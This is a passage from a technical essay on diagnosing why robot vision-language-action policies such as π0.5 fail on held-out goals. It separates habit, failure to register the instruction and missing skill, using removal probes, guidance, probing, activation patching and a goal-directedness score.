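Average success doubled without the familiar object. The policies had no further training, so they already had the skills for the tasks they now completed. A policy that succeeds in 24.4% of trials with the familiar object and 54.4% without it was failing many of the original trials for some reason other than a missing skill.

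Removing the familiar object may also have made the task easier, because it leaves more room for the arm, hides less of the scene and gives the policy fewer things to confuse. Consistent with this, π0.5 completed 62% of the trials in which it touched the requested object before the removal and 79% afterwards. If the removal had changed only which object the arm went for, the completion rate after a touch should have stayed at about 62%, and overall success should have risen to about 42.5%. It rose to 54.4%. On this rough estimate, about 18 points of the 30-point gain came from touching the right object more often and about 12 from doing better after the touch. Extra room could explain the 12 points, but so could the default itself, if the arm had sometimes left the requested object for the familiar one after a first contact.

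A good control would remove a different object. Suppose the table also holds a blue box that the robot has never trained to fetch, about as close to the green box as the red one is. The tester removes the blue box in some trials and the red box in others. If clutter is the problem, removing either box should help about equally. If only the red box matters, removing the blue one should make little difference. The gain from removing red minus the gain from removing blue estimates the red box's effect beyond clutter. Fang and colleagues did not report this comparison, so the doubling they found doesn't by itself measure the strength of the default.

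Leaving the red box's place empty is safer than putting an unfamiliar object of the same size there. A swap would be simpler and would keep the clutter constant, but the model may go to the replacement too. Chen and colleagues ran nine trials in which another object stood where the target usually stood, shifted by 10 cm. In all nine, π0.5 followed that object instead of the one named in the instruction.

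How a policy fails in the full scene also helps show whether clutter is the cause. Clutter should cause collisions, hesitation and grabs at various wrong objects. In *CAST* (2025), a standard VLA did well when the image alone was enough to identify the task, but after the experimenters added distracting objects, it often hesitated between plausible actions, such as placing something in a pot or on a cloth. π0.5 behaved differently in CF-Spatial, where it completed the original training task in 56.9% of trials. Clutter alone is a poor explanation for completing one particular task so often.

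The uninformed robot would also pass, because "fetch the box" leads to the green box when no other box is there. A pass is still evidence that the arm can do the job, but it doesn't show that the robot can fetch the green box on request. Running the reduced scene with no instruction would show how often the arm reaches the green box anyway.

### When the default outlasts its object

A policy that still fails after the default target is removed may lack the skill, or it may still be pursuing the default goal. Zhou and colleagues tested this with existing policies. In a task where the robot picks up a bottle of salad dressing, they removed the bottle but kept the instruction. The arm still went to the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on nothing. When they replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup.

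Those examples were illustrations, but Zhang and colleagues report numbers from a similar situation. They moved a bowl, a packet of cream cheese and a wine bottle to new positions in LIBERO's Goal scene and left the old positions empty. π0.5 first closed its gripper on the requested object in every trial when the object had moved by less than 20 cm, in 55% of trials between 20 and 30 cm, and in 24% beyond 30 cm. For π0, the figures were 42.5%, 0% and 0%. Emptying the old position did not reliably make the arm go to the new one.

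In both of these tests, the instruction named the object that was removed or moved, so the wording itself may have sent the arm to the old location. In a removal probe, the tester takes away the red box and asks for the *green* one, so the wording shouldn't send the arm to the red box's place. But some policies go to a scene's usual location whatever the instruction, and Zhang and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT is one of them. When Fang and colleagues removed the familiar object, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate also rose by the fewest percentage points, and it still failed 85.6% of the time. Either returning to the empty spot or being unable to do the tasks would produce that result.

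When the familiar object has been removed, recording where the gripper first closes helps show why a trial failed. If the robot closes on the requested object and drops it, the grip is the likely problem. If it closes on air where the familiar object used to be, the trial provides little evidence about its skill with the requested one. Some goals need the familiar object, so it can't be removed. For example, if the robot usually stacks a cup and the tester now wants the same cup in a basket, the tester would have to remove the stack instead.

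Two checks on the test itself should come before any of this. The first is whether the policy received the new instruction. Chen and colleagues found that LIBERO-PRO's released code took its instruction from a file name that didn't change when the task did. In the tests with changed tasks, the policy was given the old instruction but scored on the new task, so a policy that followed its instruction would have failed. The tests with reworded instructions also used the old wording, but it still described the right task. After Chen and colleagues corrected the fault, π0.5 completed 53.0% of the changed tasks in the Spatial suite, 11.0% in Object, 21.2% in Goal and 17.0% in Long. These scores are poor, but the Spatial score is far from the near-total collapse that Zhou and colleagues described.

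The fault doesn't affect the test with the missing bottle, where the instruction was supposed to stay the same. It may affect another of LIBERO-PRO's well-known examples, in which a policy behaved as usual after the researchers replaced its instruction with nonsense such as "fdsgfdsgsd". If that trial ran through the same code, the policy never received the nonsense.

The other check is whether the task is possible. Chen and colleagues wrote a program that read the target's name from the instruction, looked up the object's exact position and moved the arm there. The program completed 90 of 100 trials of the changed Object tasks, on which π0.5 scored 11.0%. Unreachable objects or a broken scoring rule therefore can't explain most of π0.5's failures. The result doesn't show that π0.5 has the skill, because the program didn't have to find the object in an image or learn how to grasp it.

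### A stronger goal signal

If the instruction affects a policy but too weakly to overcome the default, a tester can amplify its effect and see whether the robot then succeeds. Counterfactual action guidance, a correction by Fang and colleagues, can serve as such a probe. It computes the action as a_without + ω (a_with − a_without), where a_with and a_without are the actions predicted with and without the instruction. Setting ω to 1 gives the policy's normal movement, and raising it above 1 amplifies the instruction's effect.

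Suppose that the defaulting robot, given no instruction, would move 10 mm left towards the red box. Given "fetch the green box", it moves only 6 mm left, so the instruction shifts its movement 4 mm to the right. Guidance with ω = 1.5 increases that shift to 6 mm, and the robot still moves 4 mm left. With ω = 3, the shift is 12 mm, and the robot moves 2 mm right, towards the green box. A failure at one setting therefore doesn't prove that guidance can't work. But a higher ω also amplifies differences between the two movements that have nothing to do with choosing a box, and Fang and colleagues found that too much guidance made the robot clumsy. They chose 1.5 for π0 and π0.5 and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT.

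They tried two versions. One simply runs the same policy without its instruction to get a_without. The other gets it from a second model trained on the same demonstrations with the words removed. Neither version gives the robot any demonstration of the held-out goal, so a success that appears only under guidance is good evidence that the robot already had the skill. On LIBERO-CF, π0.5 changed as follows:

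| π0.5 on LIBERO-CF | No guidance | Same policy without words | Separate model without words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched requested object | 30.8% | 40.5% | 46.3% |
| Completed requested task | 13.2% | 16.8% | 21.7% |
| Touched original object | 65.6% | 59.8% | 52.2% |
| Completed original task | 60.9% | 43.5% | 36.2% |

With the first version of guidance, completions of the original task fell by 17.4 points, while completions of the requested task rose by only 3.6. The robot touched the original object almost as often as before, but it completed the original task in only about 73% of the trials with a touch, down from 93%. Most of the fall therefore came from failing to finish the original task rather than from switching targets. Counting only completed tasks would overstate how much guidance reduced the robot's tendency to pursue the original task.

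Guidance can also strengthen the default if the instruction's wording triggers it. Zhang and colleagues applied Fang and colleagues' method to scenes in which the requested object had swapped places with another. For the alphabet soup, π0.5 reached the moved can in 21 of 50 trials without guidance and in 5 with it. In most trials, the gripper closed on the butter, which was now in the soup's old place. The word "soup" apparently directed the arm to that location, and guidance strengthened this effect.

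They traced this to two routes by which an instruction reaches π0.5's movements. In the first, the parts of the network that process the image take in the object's name, and the part that plans movements reads the result. In the second, the part that plans movements reads the words directly. Across 200 trials with moved objects, blocking the route through the image reduced the number of trials in which the arm reached the moved object from 29 to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked, so familiar tasks alone would not have revealed the conflict.

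Their own form of guidance treats the routes separately. π0.5 builds each movement by starting from random numbers and correcting them step by step. If v is the normal correction, g the contribution of the image route and d the contribution of the direct route, the new correction is

v + 5g − d.

This removes the direct contribution and adds five times the image contribution to what is already there. In LIBERO-PRO's Object suite with moved objects, the share of trials in which the gripper first closed on the right object rose from 22.0% to 52.6%, and success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. For a carton of milk, the count rose from 0 of 50 trials to 46. The network's weights did not change, and no one told it where the objects were. The researchers chose the numbers 5 and 1 using some scenes that also appear in the evaluation, but two numbers can hardly encode how to pick up a carton of milk.

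Such a gain gives a lower bound on the policy's competence. At 40.8%, π0.5 had the skill for at least many of the tasks it had been failing, and it may have had the skill for more. The remaining failures don't necessarily mean that it lacked the skill. For example, neither half of the correction helped π0.5 reach a moved bottle of barbecue sauce, but the problem seems to have been finding the bottle. The name "BBQ sauce" didn't reliably direct the network's attention to it, so the correction had little useful signal to amplify. This failure doesn't show whether the arm could have gripped the bottle.

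Some interventions supply part of the solution. Li collected 20 tasks that combine parts of π0's training tasks in new ways, such as putting the cream cheese on the cabinet. π0 completed 9% of the trials. For each familiar task, Li then ran π0 on 20 demonstrations and averaged the network's internal activity at the positions of the instruction's words. When Li blanked out the instruction and added a task's average back into the network, π0 performed that task in 81% to 94% of trials, depending on the suite.

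To combine two tasks, Li changed the activity h gradually during the trial. Write T₁ and T₂ for the averages of the two tasks, and let α rise from 0 to 1 as the trial goes on. Li's formula simplifies to

h + (1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂).

At the start, this pushes the network towards the first task and away from the second. The push fades to zero halfway through, then reverses. π0 begins as if putting the cream cheese in the bowl and ends as if putting the bowl on the cabinet. The success rate rose from 9% to 83%.

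This is strong evidence that π0 had the separate skills and could physically link them. It is weaker evidence that π0 could do the tasks on request, since Li chose which two skills to combine and when to switch between them. Li also shortened the transition by hand for a wine bottle that stood close to its target bowl. Li concludes that π0 can't combine its skills on its own. If so, defaulting doesn't fully explain its original failures, because following the instruction includes working out how to combine the skills.

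In one test, Zhang and colleagues gave more help by pushing the arm in the true direction of the target. Among objects that had moved more than 30 cm, π0.5 reached 81% with this push, compared with 50% under their usual guidance. The push locates the target for the robot, which then only has to reach it. Testers should report how much help a probe gave, because a pass shows only that the policy can do the rest of the task.

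When a robot fails the probe even with guidance, any of the three causes could be responsible. Guidance doesn't help an uninformed or unskilled robot, and a defaulting robot can still fail if ω is too small or if, as with the soup, the words support the default.

### A few demonstrations

The last probe is to train the agent briefly on the held-out goal. Fang and colleagues did this with a real robot arm running π0.5. For each scene, they collected 20 demonstrations of one familiar task and zero, one or two demonstrations of each held-out task. They then tested the result in ten trials per task, with and without guidance that used the separate model without words. In "Plate" and "Basket", the arm had to move a cup to a new destination, when the familiar task was to stack it. In "Left" and "Right", the target was one of two cups on either side of an identical familiar one.

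| Held-out goal | No demonstrations, unguided / guided | One, unguided / guided | Two, unguided / guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | 3 / 8 | 2 / 7 | 8 / 9 |
| Basket | 0 / 0 | 2 / 6 | 8 / 8 |
| Left | 0 / 0 | 1 / 3 | 4 / 8 |
| Right | 0 / 0 | 3 / 4 | 2 / 5 |

With no demonstrations, guidance raised successes on Plate from 3 to 8. The robot had no example of the task in this scene, so it must have learned the skill in earlier training or from stacking cups. With only ten trials, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time if guidance made no difference. But the same gap appeared with one demonstration, which makes luck less likely.

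Basket looks very different at first because it scored zero both with and without guidance, then 8 out of 10 after two demonstrations. The demonstrations may have revealed an existing skill or taught a new one.

Two demonstrations can't have taught the robot the whole task, because they are far too few to train a new network to pick up a cup, carry it and let go of it. The robot already knew how to do those things, so most of the competence was there beforehand. But the missing part may have been something small and essential that two demonstrations would show, such as how high to lift the cup to clear the basket's rim. The failure of all ten attempts under guidance is some evidence that something was missing, though a policy with a true success rate of 25% would still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time.

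After one demonstration, the robot put the cup in the basket twice without guidance and six times with guidance. This suggests that the demonstration taught it enough to do the task fairly often, but that its old habit still got in the way. Comparing guided and unguided scores after each demonstration is a good way to separate what the robot has learned to do from what it does without guidance.

Left and Right are harder to explain. The three cups were identical, so the lack of a suitable grip is unlikely to explain zero successes in 20 guided trials. The robot may not have been able to reach those positions reliably, or the words "left" and "right" may have had too little effect for guidance to help. With guidance and two demonstrations, Left rose to 8 successes but Right only to 5. Without guidance, Right fell from 3 successes after one demonstration to 2 after two, which gives an idea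 of how much these counts vary by chance.

Fang and colleagues' experiment also differs from brief tuning. They trained a separate version of the policy for each number of demonstrations, and each version learned the familiar and held-out tasks together, whereas brief tuning would add the two examples to a finished policy with a fixed habit. The two extra examples may have kept the habit from forming as strongly rather than overcoming it afterwards. A test of what a finished policy can do should start from that policy.

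Even then, the tester should give the same two demonstrations to a policy that lacks the relevant background, because Shah and colleagues define capability by whether tuning is quick relative to teaching a model from scratch. If the tuned policy reaches 8 out of 10 and the new one stays at zero, the original policy contributed most of what was needed. This comparison still can't rule out that the original policy lacked a small part of the skill, because a policy with nine tenths of a skill will also learn the rest quickly.

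The number of demonstrations also affects how a result should be interpreted. In a test with a different real arm, a UR5e, Chen and colleagues used 400 demonstrations for each main policy. A policy trained on suitably varied layouts picked up objects from new positions in 35 of 40 trials, compared with 3 of 40 for ordinary training. Training on this many demonstrations is a useful way to improve a robot, but it no longer tests what the robot could do beforehand.

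Any extra training might help a policy, so another comparison is to give it more practice on the familiar goals alone. Results from Chen and colleagues suggest that this would help little. When they increased the training data from a quarter of LIBERO's original set to all of it, with the number of training steps fixed, success on tests with swapped objects or changed tasks stayed at least 34 points below success on the familiar tasks. If two demonstrations of the held-out goal close the gap and extra practice on familiar goals does not, then the content of the demonstrations matters, not just the additional training.

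A more revealing test would tune the policy on one held-out goal and measure another. Suppose two demonstrations with a green box also make the robot fetch a blue box on request. The demonstrations didn't show how to lift a blue box, so the robot must have got that skill elsewhere, and the tuning must have changed how it responds to requests. If the robot improves only on the green box, the tester can't tell whether the demonstrations taught it to grip that box or weakened its habit of pursuing the default goal.

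The familiar goal also needs a second test. The uninformed robot doesn't connect the word "green" with anything, but demonstrations with a green box could still make it favour green boxes. Its score on the held-out goal would then rise even though it hadn't learned the word. The tester can catch this by putting both boxes back on the table and asking for the red one. If the robot now brings the green box, the demonstrations have only changed which box it brings by default.

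## Checking whether the agent registered the goal

A competence probe can show that a robot is able to lift a green box without showing whether the word "green" has any effect on it. To find out, a tester can divide each trial into three stages:

- The agent *registers* the goal if the statement of the goal changes its processing in a way that is specific to that goal.
- It *heads for* the goal if its actions aim at the requested object or state.
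- It *completes* the goal if it brings about the requested state.

The uninformed robot fails to register the green box as its goal, the defaulting robot fails to head for it, and the unskilled robot fails to complete the task.

The tester has to infer whether the goal registered, because a camera can record only where the arm goes and what it delivers. The simplest method is to keep the scene fixed and change one word. The uninformed robot's counts stay the same. But if, in 100 trials with each word, the defaulting robot delivers 60 red boxes when the tester types "green" and 90 when the tester types "red", the word must have made a difference, because nothing else changed.

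This test can miss a weak effect. A robot with a stronger habit might deliver 95 red boxes under both instructions, even though the word "green" slightly bends the arm's path. Its deliveries would look like those of a robot that ignores the word. The tester then needs to ask an easier question, on which the habit has less influence, or inspect the inside of the network.

An agent can also register only part of a goal. Zhang and colleagues saw VLAs reach for the place where a requested object used to be. These VLAs had registered the object's name but had not connected it to the object in view.

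### A much easier question

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) faced a similar problem with language models. They took tasks the models did well and changed one of the usual rules. For example, they asked for sums in base 9, or for the output of programs in a language that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0. The models did much worse. They might have been unable to work under the new rule, or they might have ignored it and done the usual task.

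In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" stands for nine. To add 27 + 62, one starts in the right-hand column, where 7 + 2 makes nine, and writes 0 and carries 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, which gives another 0 and another carry, so the answer is 100. (In ordinary notation, the sum is 25 + 56 = 81.) A model that adds in base 10 answers 89, which isn't a valid base-9 number. Any other answer is an arithmetic slip, though some slips are informative. For instance, 90 suggests that the model carried at nine in the right-hand column but failed to carry in the next.

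Like the red box, the answer 89 shows that the model did the familiar task, but not why. A model could give this answer whether it never registered the words "base 9" or registered them and slipped back into ordinary addition. To separate the two cases, Wu and colleagues used a *comprehension check*, a much easier question that has different answers under the stated and the usual conditions. They kept the same description of base 9 and asked for the next integer after a given one. The integer after 8 is 10 in base 9 but 9 in base 10. Asking for the integer after 17 would not distinguish the bases by itself, because the answer is 18 in both.

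In symbols, let f_w be the main task under conditions w, and let g_w be the check. The check needs an input x for which

g_stated(x) ≠ g_usual(x),

and g has to be much easier than f. A model that carries after 8, and doesn't carry where it shouldn't, has taken in the rule.

If the model passes the check, the description had some effect on it. Passing doesn't show that the model can add in base 9, since knowing what follows 8 is only part of that skill. Even a model that can add in base 9 may revert to base 10 halfway through a sum. And if the check is a separate query, the model may register the rule there but miss it when the same words introduce a harder problem.

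An imperfect score on the check can still limit how much of a drop in performance misunderstanding explains. Suppose a model gets 95% of sums right in base 10, passes the check 80% of the time and gets 10% of base-9 sums right. If it registers the rule as often in the sums as in the check, and adds equally well in both bases whenever it does, it should get about 76% of the base-9 sums right. Misunderstanding would then account for 19 points of the 85-point drop, leaving 66 unexplained. Wu and colleagues use similar but less formal reasoning to argue that some of the drops they saw were too large to blame on misunderstanding.

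In a drawing task, they avoided the problem of separate queries by including the check in the drawing itself. They asked models to write code that draws an object upside down, without using a built-in rotation function, and to add a straight line at the top of the picture. If the line ends up at the bottom, the model has registered the flip. GPT-4 passed this check in the examples they show, yet it drew a house and a penguin the usual way up, and its cakes and unicorns were simplified or hard to recognize. It seems to have fallen back on the familiar task when it drew the house upright, but the badly drawn unicorn looks more like a loss of skill. Calling the house a default-goal collapse would also require evidence that GPT-4 could draw a house upside down.

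A failed check is harder to interpret, because even an easy question takes some skill. In one check for the language that counts from 1, the model had to give the character at position 4 of "qrstu". The right answer is "t", and a model that counts from 0 answers "u". A model that answers "s" may have registered the rule but miscounted. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such slips make comprehension look worse than it is.

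The tested models, including GPT-4, date from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. GPT-4 usually passed the checks but still did much worse under the changed rules, so the checks helped narrow down the cause.

A VLA that outputs only movements can't answer a question about integers, but a tester can give it an easier choice. The tester takes the red box away, puts out a green box and a blue one, and asks for each in turn. Both are easy to grip, and the robot hasn't practised fetching either. Without its usual target, the defaulting robot should fetch whichever box the tester names. The uninformed robot will favour the same box, or neither, whatever the tester types. This test is better than leaving only the green box on the table, because the uninformed robot would pass that one too.

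### Approaching, grasping and finishing

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, scored the later stages of a trial separately. Their benchmark, INT-ACT, has 50 simulated tasks, most of which ask a robot arm to put one object on another. They varied the objects, the wording and the amount of clutter, and ran each policy 72 times per task. They recorded three rates:

- The *approach* rate, which they call "intention correct", is the share of trials in which the gripper comes within 5 cm of the right object at any moment.
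- The *grasp* rate is the share in which the gripper takes hold of that object at any point.
- The *success* rate is the share in which the robot finishes the task.

They got the following results for π0 after training it further on BridgeV2, a large set of robot demonstrations:

| INT-ACT tasks | Approached | Grasped | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 99.0% | 77.8% | 47.6% |
| Unfamiliar object to pick up | 93.8% | 64.2% | 49.3% |
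| Object described by its appearance | 95.5% | 56.3% | 43.1% |
| Instruction that excludes irrelevant objects | 71.9% | 44.4% | 22.2% |
| Instruction that needs common sense | 89.5% | 45.4% | 26.4% |
| Distracting objects | 82.9% | 61.1% | 25.2% |
| Common sense and distracting objects | 38.9% | 17.2% | 10.6% |
| Average across the benchmark | 84.5% | 54.4% | 30.4% |

On average, the gripper came near the right object in 84.5% of trials, but the robot finished the task in only 30.4%. The figures for Magma, another VLA, were similar, at 85.4% and 21.6%. Fang, Zhang and colleagues call this an "intention-action gap", meaning that the policies generally identify the right task but can't reliably carry it out. If that is correct, most of the failures come after the goal has registered.

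The approach rate is too weak to support this reading. Many of the scenes contain only the object to be moved and the place to put it, so even the uninformed robot would approach the right object. The rate also counts a gripper that passes near the right object on its way to something else, and it doesn't record approaches to a familiar wrong object. So a high rate in INT-ACT doesn't conflict with the frequent wrong choices in LIBERO-CF.

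INT-ACT separately reports how often the robot moved a wrong object, which reveals failures that the averages hide. In one task, the robot has to put a carton of orange juice on a plate. Fine-tuned π0 approached the carton in 87.5% of trials and never moved anything else. With an orange added to the scene, it approached the carton in 1.4% of trials and moved a wrong object in 77.8%. In the other five tasks with distracting objects, it approached the right object at least 97% of the time, which brings the average over all six to the 82.9% in the table.

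Something similar happened with a carrot. π0 approached it in 87.5% of trials when the instruction called it a rabbit's favourite vegetable, and in every trial when the instruction named the carrot but distracting objects were on the table. When the researchers combined the indirect wording with a toy rabbit, π0 approached the carrot in only 33.3% of trials and moved a wrong object in 51.4%.

In both cases, one word in the instruction probably drew the arm to the wrong object. If so, π0 wasn't ignoring the instruction. It also doesn't seem to have fallen back on a familiar goal, since nothing suggests that it had often practised fetching the toy rabbit. A tester could check this explanation by leaving the orange on the table and asking for "the carton". If the arm still goes for the orange, the word "orange" isn't the cause.

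Fang, Zhang and colleagues also tried a kind of comprehension check on PaliGemma, the model π0 builds on, which answers questions about images in words. They showed it the first camera image of a trial and asked what the task was. It often just repeated the instruction, which it could do without understanding it. When they asked specific questions about the relevant object, it mostly answered well, and it solved the carrot puzzle on which π0 often failed.

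They conclude that training on robot data damaged PaliGemma's understanding. But the understanding may have survived and no longer influenced the movements. Their check can't separate these explanations because they questioned the version of PaliGemma from before the robot training. It also covered variations of only two tasks. Questioning the trained policy would be more informative, if it can still answer in words.

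### When the words matter after the approach

A robot can fail to grasp an object even when it has the skill, so a failed grasp doesn't establish that it registered its goal and lacked the skill. INT-ACT contains a clear example. When the instruction named a spoon, fine-tuned π0 approached it in 96% of trials and grasped it in 67%. When the instruction described the spoon by its appearance, π0 still approached it in 92% of trials but grasped it in only 15%. Since the object was the same and π0 could usually pick it up, the new wording must have disrupted the grasp.

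Translation is a more systematic test because it changes the words but not the goal, the scene or the necessary movements. In *When Does Language Matter?*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2026) translated LIBERO's instructions from English into nine other languages and tested two VLAs.

| Policy and suite | Success in English | Success in the other nine languages |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 97.9% | 6.4–15.2% |
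| OpenVLA-OFT, Object | 98.4% | 73.2–97.8% |
| π0.5, Goal | 97.6% | 11.4–16.8% |
| π0.5, Object | 98.8% | 67.8–80.8% |

The policies can do the Goal tasks, since they nearly always complete them when instructed in English. In the other languages, they score close to the 10% expected without any instruction. The non-English instructions apparently have little effect on which task the policies attempt, though a record of where the arm went would make this conclusion firmer.

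The Object suite shows that an instruction can change a policy's behaviour without conveying the goal. OpenVLA-OFT scored almost perfectly on this suite with no instruction but only 73.2% with Arabic instructions, so the Arabic made it perform worse. A change in behaviour is therefore evidence that a goal registered only if the change fits the goal.

Dong and colleagues then looked for the moments at which the words matter. At each step of a trial, they measured how strongly the predicted movement depended on the instruction compared with the image:

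r = (average sensitivity to the words) / (average sensitivity to the image).

Here, sensitivity is the size of the gradient, which estimates how much the movement would change if the input changed slightly. The ratio varied between steps, and where it was high, the networks' internal activity under a foreign instruction tended to differ most from their activity under the English one. When the researchers shifted the activity towards recorded English examples at only these steps, success rose substantially without any retraining. This supports the view that the policies had failed to register the foreign instructions. It also means that a test of the first few movements might miss the steps where registering the goal matters most.

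### Reading the goal inside the network

Researchers can also look for the goal in a network's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. In *probing*, they record the activations over many trials and train a small separate classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact from them, such as which colour the tester requested. If the probe does better than chance on new trials, the activations contain information about that fact.

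Finding the word "green" with a probe isn't enough to show that the robot registered the goal. Even the uninformed robot receives the word as an input, so a probe near the input would find it easily. Finding it close to where the network chooses a movement is more informative.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined probing with behavioural tests. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, navigate a grid with walls to reach a goal square, moving one square at a time. The model received the whole grid as text. They used five grid sizes and six wall densities, and checked whether each move lay on a shortest path to the goal.

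| Grids | Moves on a shortest path |
|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% |
| No removable walls left (density 0) | 100% |
| Density 0.6 | 87.3% |
| Mazes (density 1) | 66.6% |

The open grids test whether the model registered its goal. They are easy, but the right moves depend on where the goal is, so a model that hadn't registered the goal could not have scored perfectly. The decline on harder grids therefore looks like a limit on capability. Mirroring or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change performance.

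The model could still be distracted from a goal it had registered. When the researchers put a useless key in the grid, the model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the key on the way in 17%, and 75% of its moves off the shortest path went towards the key. The success rate alone would not have revealed this distraction. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games.

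They next trained a probe to predict what was in each square of the grid, using activations recorded just before the model began to reason about its move. The probe was right for up to 75.7% of squares. It identified between 83% and 99% of the goal squares, though it often marked neighbouring squares as the goal too. Even on the largest grids, the square it rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the real one. The activations therefore encoded the goal's approximate location.

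Arghal and colleagues used these decoded maps to reinterpret the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. They take this to mean that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. I think the figure needs a baseline. In a fairly open grid, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so many wrong moves would count as right even on a map with the goal in an arbitrary place. Scoring the same moves against maps decoded from unrelated trials would provide that baseline.

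The timing of the probe also matters. After the model had reasoned about its move, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from about 75% to 60%, while a different probe's accuracy at predicting the model's next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5% (chance is 25%). A tester who probed only for the goal's location just before the move might have concluded that the model was losing track of its goal, when it had probably used that information to choose its move.

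### Testing whether the agent uses what a probe finds

A probe shows that information is present. To find out whether it affects behaviour, researchers use *activation patching*, in which they copy activations from one run into another. With the invented robot, the procedure would be as follows:

1. The tester types "fetch the green box" and saves the activations at one layer.
2. The tester resets the scene, types "fetch the red box" and records the arm's movement.
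3. The tester repeats the red run but replaces that layer's activations with the saved ones.
4. If the arm now moves more towards the green box, the replaced activations carried information about the goal that the movement depends on.

The patch would not change the uninformed robot's movement, even if a probe could find the word "green". It should bend the defaulting robot's movement towards the green box, though perhaps not far enough to change which box the robot picks up. The tester should therefore measure the movement as well as the delivery. This can identify a robot that registers the difference between the instructions but still delivers 95 red boxes under either one.

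Arghal and colleagues ran preliminary patching experiments on their grid model, using pairs of grids that differed in where the goal or the agent was. The model's choice of move changed only when they patched all layers at once, and only at the text of the grid or immediately before the move. Patching a single layer at the positions where probes had decoded the map had no effect. The goal could be decoded there, but there is no evidence that the model was using that copy. Other layers may hold the same information and make up for the change. The effect of the all-layer patch at the grid text is unsurprising, because that patch comes close to showing the model a different grid.

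Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, applied patching to π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 in October 2026. They took 10,000 moments from demonstrations of LIBERO's longer tasks and altered the instructions in five ways. They used synonyms, more general words ("fruit" for "apple"), reversed directions ("left" for "right"), names of objects that weren't in the scene, and no words at all. They then put activations from the original instruction into the run with the altered one, and measured the effect at each layer ℓ as

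effect(ℓ) = M(altered run with original activations at ℓ) − M(altered run).

M measures the error in the predicted movement relative to the original demonstration. A large effect means the layer carries information from the instruction that influences the movement.

Both models reacted strongly to a missing instruction and especially to reversed directions. They reacted much less to rewording, as one would hope, but they also reacted much less when the instruction named an absent object. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym, as one would expect if the model picks its object mainly from the scene. But the scene is often a good guide in these longer tasks. π0.5 still completed 71% to 78% of them with foreign instructions in Dong and colleagues' tests, so the result may not carry over to scenes where several tasks are possible.

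The reaction to reversed directions is also ambiguous. If the arm moved left in the demonstration and the instruction now says "right", the model's movement could depart from the demonstration because the model understands the new word or merely because the word confuses it. Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge that their method shows whether language influences the movement, not whether the model interprets it correctly. Comparing the predicted movement with a demonstration of the *altered* instruction would help distinguish understanding from confusion.

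Their results for π0.5 have a further problem. Patching every layer separately takes a lot of computation, so they mostly used *attribution patching*, which estimates the effect of patching from gradients. They checked the estimates against real patching on some layers. The correlation was 0.95 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 for π0.5, and for reversed directions in π0.5 the estimate and the real effect had opposite signs. The estimates therefore don't reliably show which layers of π0.5 use the instruction.

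### Present, influential and strong enough

Together, these experiments suggest that a goal can be decodable without being used. Wulff and Cangelosi discuss two other studies that also support this. According to their summary, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), by Grant, Zhao and Wang, found that fine-tuned VLAs rely almost entirely on vision. When the instruction was empty, inserting the visual activations alone restored nearly the same behaviour. The other study introduced COAST, a method that steers a VLA's activations towards patterns associated with success, and found that VLAs often hold more information about a task than they act on by default.

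This creates a case between the uninformed and the defaulting robot. Suppose a probe finds "green" deep in the network, but no patch that changes the colour affects the arm. The robot behaves as if it were uninformed, but an engineer might only need to connect what the network already represents to the robot's movements, rather than teach it colour words. For diagnosing behaviour, I would count this robot as one that hasn't registered its goal, since the three stages concern what happens when it acts.

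A goal can also influence an agent too weakly. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) found this in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, which studied agents that receive a target state instead of words. Researchers often train such agents on recordings, using a state reached later in each recording as the goal. Zhou, Dong and Kao varied how far ahead these goals lay. At test time, a planner gave every agent only nearby goals, one after another. The agents that had learned by imitation from distant goals did much worse than the others, even though their test goals were no harder.

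They trace this to a distant goal giving little information about the next action. If the goal is a final arrangement of three blocks, there may be six orders in which to place them, and the agent can't tell from the arrangement which block to pick up first. Let S be the current state, A the next action and G the goal. The information that the goal adds about the action, I(A; G | S), may fall as the goal moves further away, but it can't rise. As with the scenes that allow only one task, an agent can then fit its training data fairly well while making little use of its goal.

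To check this, the researchers made small changes to either the goal or the current state and measured how much each agent's action changed. Agents that had trained on more distant goals responded less to the goal and more to the state, even when the goal was close. The researchers then trained new agents on distant goals while making their sensitivity to goal and state resemble that of an agent trained on nearby goals. Performance improved across 16 environments, with the largest gains in tasks that involve arranging several objects. This is good evidence that weak sensitivity to the goal was a cause of the failures and not just a side effect.

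A similar measurement could help with a held-out goal, but it has to test that goal specifically, because a robot may respond strongly to the difference between "red" and "blue" and hardly at all to "green". Measuring sensitivity to small changes may also miss a response to large ones, since an agent can ignore a goal that shifts by a centimetre and still react when it moves across the table.

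## Measuring performance against estimated capability

An agent that responds only weakly to its goal may still make some progress towards it, so a tester may want to know how much of its ability the agent uses. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) proposed a score that compares how well an agent does with how well it could have done by fully using its skills. They tried the score on language models that stack simulated blocks, but a tester could adapt the calculation to a robot with a held-out goal.

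### The score

Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness, GD, as

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_full] − E[R_random]).

- R is the return, the total reward from one attempt. If the task is to build a tall tower, R can be the tower's height.
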